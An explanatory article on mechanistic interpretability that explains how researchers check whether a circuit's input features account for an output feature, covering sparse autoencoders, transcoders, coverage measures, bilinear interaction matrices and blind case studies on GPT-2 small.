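# Checking whether the input features of a circuit explain an output feature

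## What a circuit explanation claims and how its parts are read

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by analysing the computation inside it. In language models, the usual unit of explanation is the feature, a quantity inside the network that is high on some passages, zero on most others, and ideally tracks one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script. A circuit is a set of features and the connections among them. The smallest circuit explanation lists the input features that make a single feature deeper in the model, the output feature, active. Researchers check such a list largely by reading the passages where each feature is active, deciding what the feature responds to, and judging whether the input features together explain the output feature.

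### The parts of the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream for each one. Each layer of the model adds to this vector twice. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer adds something computed from the current token's vector alone. Because layers only add to the vector, at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier components have added. The circuit analysis method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) relies on this sum. Without it, there would be little reason to expect that one feature could equal a weighted sum of two others.

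The individual neurons of an MLP layer make poor units for this purpose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better units. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector **x** from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

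$$\mathbf{a} = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of **a** is the activation of one feature. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training penalises both the gap between **x** and its reconstruction and the total activation in **a**. The second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might break the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a playing-sports feature. Dictionaries can be very large, and Bricken and colleagues trained some with up to 131,072 features for an MLP layer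 of 512 neurons.

A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. This matters for circuits because an SAE describes the model's state at one point and does not simplify the MLP between two such points, where the neurons' effects change from one input to the next. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the connection strength between two features is a fixed number that depends only on their weights. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, similarly replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a "cross-layer transcoder" and traces computation through it.

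SAEs have had mixed success as practical tools. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting a given concept or steering a model towards one, and note that Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its SAE research in response. They argue that SAEs are still strong at finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Listing the inputs of a feature is a task of that kind, so the negative results are limited evidence about how well SAEs do it. But part of their explanation for those results also applies here, namely that a reconstruction holds less information than the original vector. A list of input features can't include anything the SAE or transcoder drops.

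### What the explanation asserts

Written out, a circuit explanation of one output feature is a small formula:

$$\text{output} \approx \text{ReLU}(\text{bias} + s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + \dots + s_n a_n)$$

Here $a_1$ is the activation of the first input feature on the current token, and $s_1$ is its connection strength. The product $s_1 a_1$ is the feature's contribution.

Dunefsky and colleagues derive this form for transcoders. An output feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, plus a bias, passed through ReLU. The residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the dot product splits into one term for each component. If a transcoder imitates an earlier MLP well enough, that MLP's term splits further into one contribution from each transcoder feature. Attention heads also contribute terms, which a list restricted to transcoder features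 at the same token omits.

Readers scanning a list of inputs usually pay too little attention to the bias. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example ReLU(2.1·f₁ + 1.5·f₂ − 4). If both inputs usually reach about 3 when they are active, either weighted input alone exceeds the threshold of 4, and the output behaves like "f₁ or f₂". If they usually reach 1.5, only their weighted sum exceeds 4, and the same formula behaves like "f₁ and f₂". Interpreting the output therefore requires knowing how active the inputs usually are, as well as their names, their weights and the bias.

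The formula is a claim about all contexts, including those nobody has looked at. Dunefsky and colleagues use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate why this is difficult to check. If an experiment on one sentence shows that this feature helps to activate a later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether there are sentences where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one is not.

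Validating the explanation therefore involves three questions:

1. Is each input feature interpretable?
2. Do the meanings of the inputs fit the meaning of the output?
3. Do the inputs together account for the output's activations?

Bricken and colleagues set similar tests for a whole dictionary of features. They require that people can understand when each feature is active, that its downstream effects are consistent with that understanding, and that the features explain a significant portion of what the layer does. The tests for a single output feature are narrower, but not obviously easier to pass.

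### Reading a feature

Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that a text has or lacks and that people can describe in words. A feature is interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. To check this, researchers collect contexts from a corpus, rank them by activation, and sample from the lower ranges as well as the top. They then write a description and look for contexts that contradict it.

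Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collected contexts for each feature by running models over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recording where the feature was active. The corpus limits which contexts are available to read. In their largest dictionary for Gemma 2 9b, an open model from Google, about 15% of the features in a layer never activated on this sample. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share fell to 5%.

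The reader then ranks the passages by the feature's activation value. Those with the highest values are the feature's top-activating contexts, and many published readings use little else. Dunefsky and colleagues read 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, in shuffled order and without knowing which kind they were looking at. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not; for the SAE features the counts were 38, 8 and 4. These results are encouraging evidence that inputs can have readable meanings. However, they saw only the strongest activations, and a feature whose meaning seems clear there may have no clear meaning at weaker ones.

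Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. For one feature they studied, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, compared with 0.13% of the training tokens. The share is 25% among the feature's weakest activations and 98% above an activation of 5, so "Arabic script" describes the feature well when it is strongly active but poorly near zero. How much the poor fit near zero matters depends on how the description is used. In that one-layer model, larger activations have larger effects on the output, so misreading the weak ones matters less. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a compromise between the two kinds of sampling, taking up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quarter of the nonzero range.

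The description of a feature depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 passages per feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short description. They then had a second model use the description in two tests. In *detection*, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature; in *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones. Guessing gets about half of the answers right on either test. For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly produced a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activation strengths produced a description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

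For another feature, the top contexts worked better. They produced a clear description, food and especially leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. The wider sample included so many weak examples that the describing model wrote about prepositions, articles and words of quantity instead, and the detection score fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. Wider sampling still did better on average across the more than 500 features compared. For any particular input feature in a circuit, it is probably safer to write both descriptions and see where they disagree.

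The next step is to look for cases where the description fails, which can happen in two ways. Bricken and colleagues call a feature *specific* if the described context is usually present when the feature is active, and *sensitive* if the feature is usually active when the context is present. The Arabic feature does well on specificity but less well on sensitivity. It stays off on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", where another Arabic feature is active instead. If an output feature depends on Arabic text in general, its list of input features needs to include both, and even a good description of the first would not show a reader that the second was missing.

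Good counterexamples take some effort to find. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in under 0.1% of the text. A random inactive passage will therefore rarely contain the word in question, and without the word it cannot show whether a feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest looking for counterexamples among passages that activate a similar feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 such passages per feature. It also uses separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them.

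Labels made with less care are common. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe labels that a language model wrote from ten random activating and ten random non-activating phrases. That is enough for sorting documents but rather little evidence for a claim about a circuit. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes two useful precautions. It freezes the description before testing it on four active and four inactive passages, so nobody can adjust the wording to fit the results. In a separate check, a judge looks at ten strongly activating passages and records whether a rule about surface form alone would explain the pattern.

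Corpus examples can also miss a pattern entirely. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a feature with 45 stored examples on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The English word "the" dominated those examples. Testing tokens from the model's vocabulary in short fixed templates uncovered 22 other tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the stored examples. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, they pointed to a multilingual pattern of words for location, so a label based only on the 45 stored examples would have been wrong.

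### When meanings fit

Once every feature has a description, the reader compares the inputs' descriptions with the output's to see whether they fit. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, studied features in adjacent layers and found that many pass through from one layer to the next, some behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones, and some become more specialised. An input can therefore fit if it means the same thing as the output, supplies one ingredient of it, or covers a broader category. An input with a negative connection strength fits if its description covers something the output leaves out.

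Accepting several kinds of fit is justified, since models do compute in all these ways, but it makes the test easier to pass. A determined reader can find an explanation for many lists of input features, though the numbers leave less room for interpretation.

### Strength, contribution and coverage

In an invented example, an output feature seems to mean "wet weather". It has a bias of −0.5 and three listed inputs, which respond to rain, storms and umbrellas respectively. Context A is a passage about a downpour, and context B is about a leaking tap.

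| | Connection strength | Activation in A | Contribution in A | Activation in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Storms | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| **Predicted output** | | | **2.5** | | **0** |
| **True output** | | | **3.0** | | **3.0** |

In a transcoder, at least, the connection strength between two features is the same in both columns, while an input's contribution depends on the context. Rain has a strength of 0.6, but it contributes 2.4 in the downpour and nothing at the tap. Strength and contribution can also rank the inputs differently, because some features reach higher activations than others. If the umbrella feature reached 30 in a third passage, it would contribute 3.0 there, more than rain does in context A, despite having the smallest weight in the list. A reader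 who keeps only the strongest connections may therefore drop an input that matters a lot where it is active.

Coverage is the share of the output's activation that the listed inputs account for over many contexts. In context A the prediction reaches 2.5 of 3.0, or 83%. In context B the sum is −0.5, ReLU turns it into zero, and the coverage is nil. Over the two contexts together it is 2.5 out of 6.0, about 42%. (One could also count before the bias. The inputs in A then have to supply 3.5 and do supply 3.0, which is 86%. A coverage figure needs its formula beside it.)

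The inputs rain, storms and umbrellas don't explain why the output feature is active in context B, the passage about the tap. The list would still easily pass a check based on meaning alone, because each input is readable and fits wet weather, and its prediction in context A is close. The output feature may really mean "water where it isn't wanted", in which case the list is missing the most important input, something like dripping or leaking. Reading more contexts for rain, storms and umbrellas would never reveal this, because all three are inactive in context B. To find context B, one has to start with contexts where the output is active and look for those where the inputs are not. Searching for contexts where the inputs are active and the output is not catches a different error, the one in the second Polish-surname question.

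The missing activation may also come from something other than a single omitted feature. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for building such graphs, computes direct effects from features, input tokens and "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. A good dictionary reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. The features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recover 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to the model's predictions, but that figure is for the whole layer, and coverage of individual output features could range from very good to very bad. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* notes that a feature in a standard SAE is typically slightly sensitive to many earlier features, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect. When they do, a short list of input features will explain the output feature poorly, even if every feature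 on the list is correct.

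## Output features written as sums and products of input features

Researchers have worked out formulas like the made-up wet-weather example for features in trained models. In *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs*, a post from December 2023, Logan Riggs, Sam Mitchell and Adam Kaufman fitted such formulas by regression. Some have only two or three terms, so a reader can check every input.

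### Fitting a short sum

Riggs and his co-authors studied Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. For each of five layers, they used two SAEs. One decomposes the residual stream before the MLP into input features (IF), and the other decomposes the MLP's output into output features (OF). They then trained a weight matrix, W, to predict every output feature's activation from the input features' activations on the same token. Each row of W contains the connection strengths for one output feature.

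They first checked whether a weighted sum was enough. Adding a ReLU to the end of the sum barely changed the error, but adding a hidden layer, which turns the predictor into a small MLP, reduced it. A bias didn't help, so they left it out. They then compared the sum with the small MLP on each output feature, scaled the errors by layer, and counted a feature as linear if the sum's scaled error was less than 0.001 above the MLP's. By that standard, 78% of the output features in layer 1 are linear, and between 96% and 99.1% in layers 2 to 5.

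These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The post calls the threshold "sort of arbitrary". The test also compares two predictions, so an output feature can pass even if both predict it badly. Rare features pass particularly easily. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, with an activation of 3, a predictor that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0009 before scaling. Jacobian sparse autoencoders, a later method, test more directly how linear these connections are.

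To get lists short enough to read, the researchers refitted the linear output features with a penalty on the weights:

$$\text{loss} = \text{MSE}(F_2,\; W F_1) + \alpha \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ hold the activations of the input and output features, and MSE is the mean squared error. The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight and pushes most weights towards zero. The constant α sets the trade-off between short input lists and accurate predictions. Riggs and his co-authors tried six values from 10⁻⁷ to 100 and plotted the error against the total size of the weights. The curve bent at 10⁻³, where the error was slightly higher than they wanted, so they chose 8 × 10⁻⁴. The length of an input list therefore depends partly on their choice of α, and a smaller value would presumably have given the formulas below more terms.

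### "Former", "old" and "young"

One of the fitted formulas, from layer 1, is

$$\text{OF30} = 0.26\,\text{IF2797} + 0.23\,\text{IF259} + 0.10\,\text{IF946}$$

IF2797 is active on the word "former", IF259 on "old" and IF946 on "young". OF30 is active on all three words, but about half as strongly on "young" as on the other two. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the weights if the inputs reach similar activations. In one displayed context, IF2797 reaches 9.4 on "former", so its contribution is about 2.4.

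The post describes this sum as a weighted OR. The description fits because the inputs respond to different words, so they are rarely active on the same token. The sum therefore usually has at most one large term, and without a negative bias, that term is enough to activate the output feature.

It is less clear whether the three meanings form one idea. "Old" and "young" are both about age, and "former" is close to one sense of "old", since somebody's old boss is usually a former boss. But "former" and "young" have little in common except through "old". A description like "adjectives that place someone or something in time" covers all three, but it also covers "new", "recent" and "ancient". The formula predicts no activation on those words unless one of the three inputs also responds to them. If OF30 is active on "new", the list is probably missing an input. If it isn't, the description is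 too broad, and "former, old or young" is the better label, even though it is hardly a concept. The post reports neither such a test nor a coverage figure for OF30.

A second formula, also from layer 1, has a negative weight:

$$\text{OF505} = 0.68\,\text{IF3021} - 0.21\,\text{IF729}$$

Both inputs respond to "said" and similar verbs. IF729 responds to them shortly after a quotation, and in one context its activation fell from 5.1 to zero when the researchers removed the quotation mark. OF505 is active on "said" when no quotation comes before it. The negative term therefore excludes the cases that follow a quotation, which amounts to "A and not B". These meanings fit together better than those of OF30.

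IF3021 may do most of the selecting by itself, with the subtraction of IF729 making only a small correction. On a quoted "said", the formula reaches zero only if IF729 is at least 3.2 times as active as IF3021 (0.68 divided by 0.21). According to the post, the contexts where IF3021 is strongly active are also almost all unquoted. Comparing the two activations on the same quoted examples would test this.

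### What the linear fit missed

Many of the output features that the sum predicted worst, relative to the small MLP, were what the post calls outlier features. These have very high activations on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. They made up four of the five worst-predicted features in layer 2, and two of the five in each of layers 1, 3 and 4. In layer 5, the worst-predicted features also had extremely high activations, mostly on unusual tokens.

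The small MLP predicted these features better, but it didn't make them easier to explain. For the worst output feature in layer 4, 112 of the MLP's hidden units had weights above 0.1, compared with 9 for the median output feature. When the researchers examined the hidden units themselves, about 80% of those in layer 1 seemed to respond to a single thing, but only 1 of the 30 they looked at in layer 3 did.

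The method's main weakness, which the post acknowledges, is that the weights come from correlations. If two input features tend to be active together and only one affects the output, regression can give weight to the wrong one, and a reader would probably find the wrong one just as plausible. A smaller problem is that the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, so predictions will tend to be too low.

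### Why some outputs need a product

A sum without a bias also cannot express AND. Suppose an output feature is active only when two inputs are active together. The sum must be zero for each input alone, so both weights must be zero, which makes the sum zero for the pair as well. A bias and a ReLU can produce an AND, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 4, but a single unusually active input will still cross the threshold alone. A product avoids this because it is zero whenever either factor is zero. The roughly logical combinations that Balcells, Lerner and colleagues found between adjacent layers suggest that this limitation of sums matters in practice.

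Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a type of MLP whose output is a sum of products by design. Many current models have gated MLPs. A gated MLP multiplies the input vector **x** by two matrices, W and V, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function. Its hidden unit number *k* is

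$$g_k = (\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{x})(\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^T(\mathbf{w}_k \mathbf{v}_k^T)\,\mathbf{x}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $\mathbf{v}_k$ are the *k*-th rows of W and V. Another matrix turns the hidden units into the layer's output, and the output feature's encoder vector takes a weighted sum of that. Both steps are linear, so together they give each hidden unit a fixed weight $u_k$. Before the ReLU, the output feature's value is

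$$\sum_k u_k\, g_k = \mathbf{x}^T Q\, \mathbf{x}, \qquad Q = \sum_k u_k\, \mathbf{w}_k \mathbf{v}_k^T$$

This is a quadratic form, meaning that every term multiplies two entries of **x** together. Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. Because **x** appears on both sides of Q, only the symmetric part of Q affects the result, so we can treat Q as symmetric.

The last step replaces **x** with the SAE's reconstruction of it, a sum of input features' decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$ multiplied by their activations $a_i$:

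$$\text{output} \approx \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}\, a_i a_j\Big), \qquad s_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i^T Q\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

The connection strength $s_{ij}$ now belongs to a pair of input features, which together raise the output if it is positive and lower it if it is negative. The self-interaction $s_{ii}$ gives the effect of an input feature on its own. Unlike the regression weights in the post, these strengths are computed directly from the model's weights and the two dictionaries. The expression $\mathbf{x}^T Q\,\mathbf{x}$ is exact for every $\mathbf{x}$ and becomes approximate only when SAE features replace $\mathbf{x}$.

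The full formula is far too long to read. The dictionaries in the example below have 2,048 features, which gives about 2.1 million possible pairs for each output feature. With 30 features active on a token, 465 of these pairs (counting self-pairs) can contribute there. One way to shorten the formula is to keep the largest interactions. The other is to split Q into eigenvectors:

$$\mathbf{x}^T Q\, \mathbf{x} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$$

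Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is an eigenvector of Q, a direction in the layer's input space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how strongly that direction contributes and with which sign. Each term involves only one eigenvector, so the eigenvectors contribute separately. Dropping the terms whose eigenvalues are smallest in magnitude gives the best approximation to Q for a given number of terms.

A small invented case shows what an AND looks like in this form. Take two inputs, "not" and "bad", with perpendicular decoder vectors of length one, no self-interactions and a pair strength of 0.2. The pair appears twice in the double sum, so

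$$\text{output} = 0.4\, a_{\text{not}}\, a_{\text{bad}} = 0.1\,(a_{\text{not}} + a_{\text{bad}})^2 - 0.1\,(a_{\text{not}} - a_{\text{bad}})^2$$

If one input has an activation of 2 and the other is inactive, both squares equal 4 and the terms cancel. If both inputs have an activation of 2, the first term is 1.6 and the second is zero. An AND therefore shows up as two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

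Products also make contributions harder to measure. Removing either "not" or "bad" takes away the whole 1.6, so if a researcher removes one input at a time, the two contributions add up to 3.2, twice the actual output. To measure coverage for a formula like this, the researcher has to count pairs of inputs.

### The sentiment-negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In layer 4 they found an output feature they call *not-good*. It is active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and it makes positive words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. For example, it is active in a story where Lily's mother tells her to stay away from a ladder because it was not safe. A partner feature, *not-bad*, is also active on negations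 but makes negative words more likely. The two features' decoder vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975).

Among the 15 strongest interactions for *not-good*, the large positive ones pair an input feature that promotes negative words with an input feature for negation. Both features have negligible self-interactions, so neither has much effect alone. *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), the researchers' short summary of the work, describes this as an AND between sentiment and negation. When a story has turned frightening, the model already favors negative words, but after "not" it should favor positive ones.

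Someone reading these inputs one at a time could easily reject them. A feature for bad endings seems a strange input for a feature that promotes "good", and negation on its own has nothing to do with sentiment. Similarly, an output feature for criticism might need "not" and "good" together, though neither word is critical by itself. We therefore have to check whether the combined meaning of each pair of inputs fits the output feature.

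Most of the listed inputs make sense when read as pairs. Their labels include "crashing and breaking", "dangerous actions", "bad ending" and "negation of attribute". The one positive-sentiment feature among the strongest interactions has the opposite sign, which also fits. But one contributing feature, which the researchers label "body parts", has no obvious link to negated sentiment. It may be mislabelled, or the connection may be real but not fit this explanation, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

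The eigenvalues are consistent with the AND reading. Two of them, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest, much like the matched pair in the invented case.

### Correlation as a measure of coverage

Pearce and colleagues then tested how well the shortened formula, which keeps only the two large eigenvalues, predicts the activation of *not-good*. Across many tokens, the correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.66, or 0.76 when they counted only tokens where the feature was active. A straight-line fit could therefore explain 44% and 58% of the variation, which are the squares of the correlations. That leaves quite a lot unexplained, even though the researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

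This test also checks the reading only indirectly, because the correlation is for two eigenvectors, while the reading is based on 15 pairs of features. The eigenvectors line up with the groups of features as expected, but nobody has shown that the 15 pairs predict the activation equally well.

Correlation differs from coverage in other ways too. A formula that always predicts half the true activation has a correlation of 1 but a coverage of 50%. Pearce and colleagues leave out inactive tokens in their wider tests, which is reasonable because noise dominates on those tokens, but the resulting correlations don't measure how often a formula predicts activations that never happen. A correlation over many tokens is still much better evidence than a set of inputs that sounds right.

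The wider tests used the TinyStories model and two larger bilinear models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The average correlation on active tokens was around 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and most output features were above 0.75 with two. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, eight had correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 and the ninth had 0.46. Low correlations occurred mainly for features that never become very active. The cherry-picked circuit is therefore fairly typical in how well two eigenvectors predict it, though it is probably unusually easy to interpret.

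The results depend heavily on the SAE that defines the output features. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured the correlation with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of the model's loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
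| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than triples, while the usual measures of SAE quality barely improve. The language model is the same in every column, so when a short formula predicts an output feature badly, the cause may be an undertrained dictionary, which would be hard to detect from the standard quality measures.

### Beyond bilinear models

The quadratic formula has limits even in bilinear models. Without biases it has no linear terms, so the layer could only express a feature such as "former, old or young" as a sum of squares, where doubling an input quadruples its effect. Adding biases would supply linear terms, but Pearce and colleagues found that training often fails to make good use of them. An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another and the model's concepts need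 not be. This matters more for output features that need many eigenvectors.

The larger limitation is that most deployed language models aren't bilinear. They typically use SwiGLU, a gated MLP that keeps the nonlinear function. Performance only partly explains this choice. In Pearce and colleagues' small-scale comparison, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data, but the two performed about equally for the same training time. Riggs also found almost no difference between them in models of about 500 million parameters, reported in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. These models are tiny by current standards. Belrose and Rigg (2025) still call the bilinear design unconventional in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*.

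One way round this is to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama-1.1B while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy they trained without the change. The conversion seems to need little training and to raise the loss only slightly, but the original model may compute the same output feature differently, so a circuit found in the converted model may not explain the original.

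Belrose and Rigg calculate the quadratic function that best approximates an ordinary or gated MLP, without changing the model, by assuming that its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Their quadratics explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a one-hidden-layer MLP that classifies images of handwritten digits, but the inputs for this task suit the Gaussian assumption unusually well. They suggest applying the method to transformers but have not yet done so. They note that if the best quadratic fits a language model's MLP badly, their approach can do little on its own to interpret that MLP.

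## Predicting what a feature means from its inputs before reading its contexts

Someone who already knows what an output feature responds to can usually make its inputs sound reasonable. In a stricter test, the analyst uses only the inputs to predict what the output feature should respond to, writes the prediction down, and only then reads the feature's top-activating contexts. Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine of these tests, which they called blind case studies, on the language model GPT-2 small. To run them, they needed connection strengths for a model with ordinary MLPs.

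### A linear approximation of the MLP

The same researchers had made a first attempt in early 2024, in a two-week project on models with one or two layers. They used SAE features trained on MLP activations and approximated the MLP by a straight line around one token in one context:

$$\mathbf{e}\cdot\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{constant} + \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

Here **e** is the SAE feature's encoder vector and **x** is the residual stream entering the MLP. The vector **g** is the gradient, which measures how much the feature's value would change if each entry of **x** changed slightly. For values close to **x**, **g** acts as an encoder vector in the residual stream, so an earlier component's contribution to the feature is the dot product of **g** with that component's output. Taking the dot product of **g** with each token's embedding (its initial vector) ranks the vocabulary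 by how strongly each token would directly raise the feature's value. The researchers call this a de-embedding.

De-embeddings can reveal behaviour that top-activating contexts don't show. Judging by its top contexts, one feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, which is common in code. Its de-embedding also pointed to unrelated tokens, including the Hindi character ह, and the feature does sometimes activate on them.

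The researchers compared these results with resample ablation, a causal test in which they replaced a component's output with its output on a different text and measured how much the feature's activation changed. The two methods generally agreed but disagreed about a feature for the "'t" in words like "don't". The linear approximation suggested that attention was irrelevant to this feature, while ablation suggested that it mattered, and the researchers trusted the ablation.

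A more basic problem with the approximation is that **g** changes from one token to the next, so a connection strength calculated from it describes one context and may differ in another. (Jacobian sparse autoencoders also use derivatives as connection strengths.) These early studies also weren't blind, because the researchers looked at the top-activating contexts before tracing the inputs.

### Connection strengths from a transcoder

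A transcoder makes the strength independent of the context. The dot product of the output feature's encoder vector **e** with the residual stream splits, as before, into one term for each earlier component. For an earlier MLP, we can substitute the output of its transcoder, which is a constant plus the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$ of its features, each multiplied by the feature's activation $a_i$. That MLP's term becomes

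$$\mathbf{e}\cdot\text{MLP}_{\text{earlier}} \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i \underbrace{a_i}_{\text{depends on context}}\;\underbrace{(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e})}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Input feature $i$ therefore contributes $a_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e})$ to the output feature. Its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the direction that activates the output feature, so the connection is strong and positive when the two vectors point the same way. Only the activation $a_i$ depends on the text.

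This partly answers the earlier question of whether English surnames would activate the same later feature as Polish ones. We can compute $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}$ for an English-surname feature to see whether it pushes the later feature up, without finding a sentence that contains an English surname. Whether that is enough to activate the later feature still depends on the bias and the other inputs.

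The connections between features are not quite fixed, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each MLP by an amount that varies with the context. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this scale as a constant estimated from the activations. For direct connections, the same scale applies to every input on a given token, so it changes the size of the contributions but not their ranking.

Attention needs a second formula. If a head carries information from an earlier token *s* to the current token, that token's contribution through the head is

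$$A_s\,\big(W_{OV}^T\,\mathbf{e}\big)\cdot\mathbf{x}_s$$

where $A_s$ is how strongly the head attends to token *s*, $\mathbf{x}_s$ is that token's residual stream before the attention heads act, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The vector $W_{OV}^T\mathbf{e}$ acts like a new encoder vector at the earlier token, so the analyst can look for input features there in the same way. The method takes $A_s$ as given and doesn't explain why the head attended to that token.

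The analyst can then repeat the calculation for each important input, then for that input's own inputs, and so on down to layer 0, GPT-2's first layer, keeping only the largest contributions at each step. At layer 0, a de-embedding usually makes a feature's meaning clear. For example, the top-ranked tokens for one layer-0 feature are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". A reader can recognise these as endings of surnames, mainly Polish and other European ones, without reading any passages of text.

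### A blind study of a semicolon feature

For the blind studies, the researchers picked features at random from the layer 8 transcoder. They could not look at the text of any context, and referred to contexts and tokens by number. They could still calculate activations and contributions on the hidden text and use anything that depends only on weights, including de-embeddings.

These rules guard against two mistakes. A reader who has already seen the contexts may look only for inputs that match them, and may ignore any spurious inputs the method produces. Ignoring those makes the method look more reliable than it is. Writing down a prediction first also limits what the reader can claim about the contexts afterwards. For example, ten passages with semicolons in citations also share surnames, dates and an academic tone. Without a written prediction that the contexts could contradict, a reader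 could pick whichever of these matched the inputs.

One study concerned feature 355. In the first 12,800 contexts, it exceeded an activation of 11 in only 11 of them. The researchers chose context 5701, where the feature has an activation of 11.91 on token 37, and traced its inputs:

| Token | Evidence from the inputs | Inferred text |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A layer-0 feature with "(" at the top of its de-embedding | Opening bracket |
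| 35 | A layer-6 feature with strong fixed connections from two surname features | Part of a surname |
| 36 | A layer-0 feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 | Year |
| 37 | Two layer-0 features for semicolons, and a layer-6 feature that has both among its strongest connections | Semicolon |

A second context gave a similar pattern of bracket, year and semicolon. A feature whose de-embedding included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" also contributed. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations, and then read the text. Context 5701 contains "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top-activating contexts also fitted the guess.

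One detail of the reconstruction was wrong. Other layer-0 features had indicated "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34. If the year is token 36, token 35 must be the comma after "Poeck". So the layer-6 feature was active on a comma, and information about the surname had probably reached it through attention. Its strongest fixed connections indicated the right subject, but they weren't the ones that activated it in this context.

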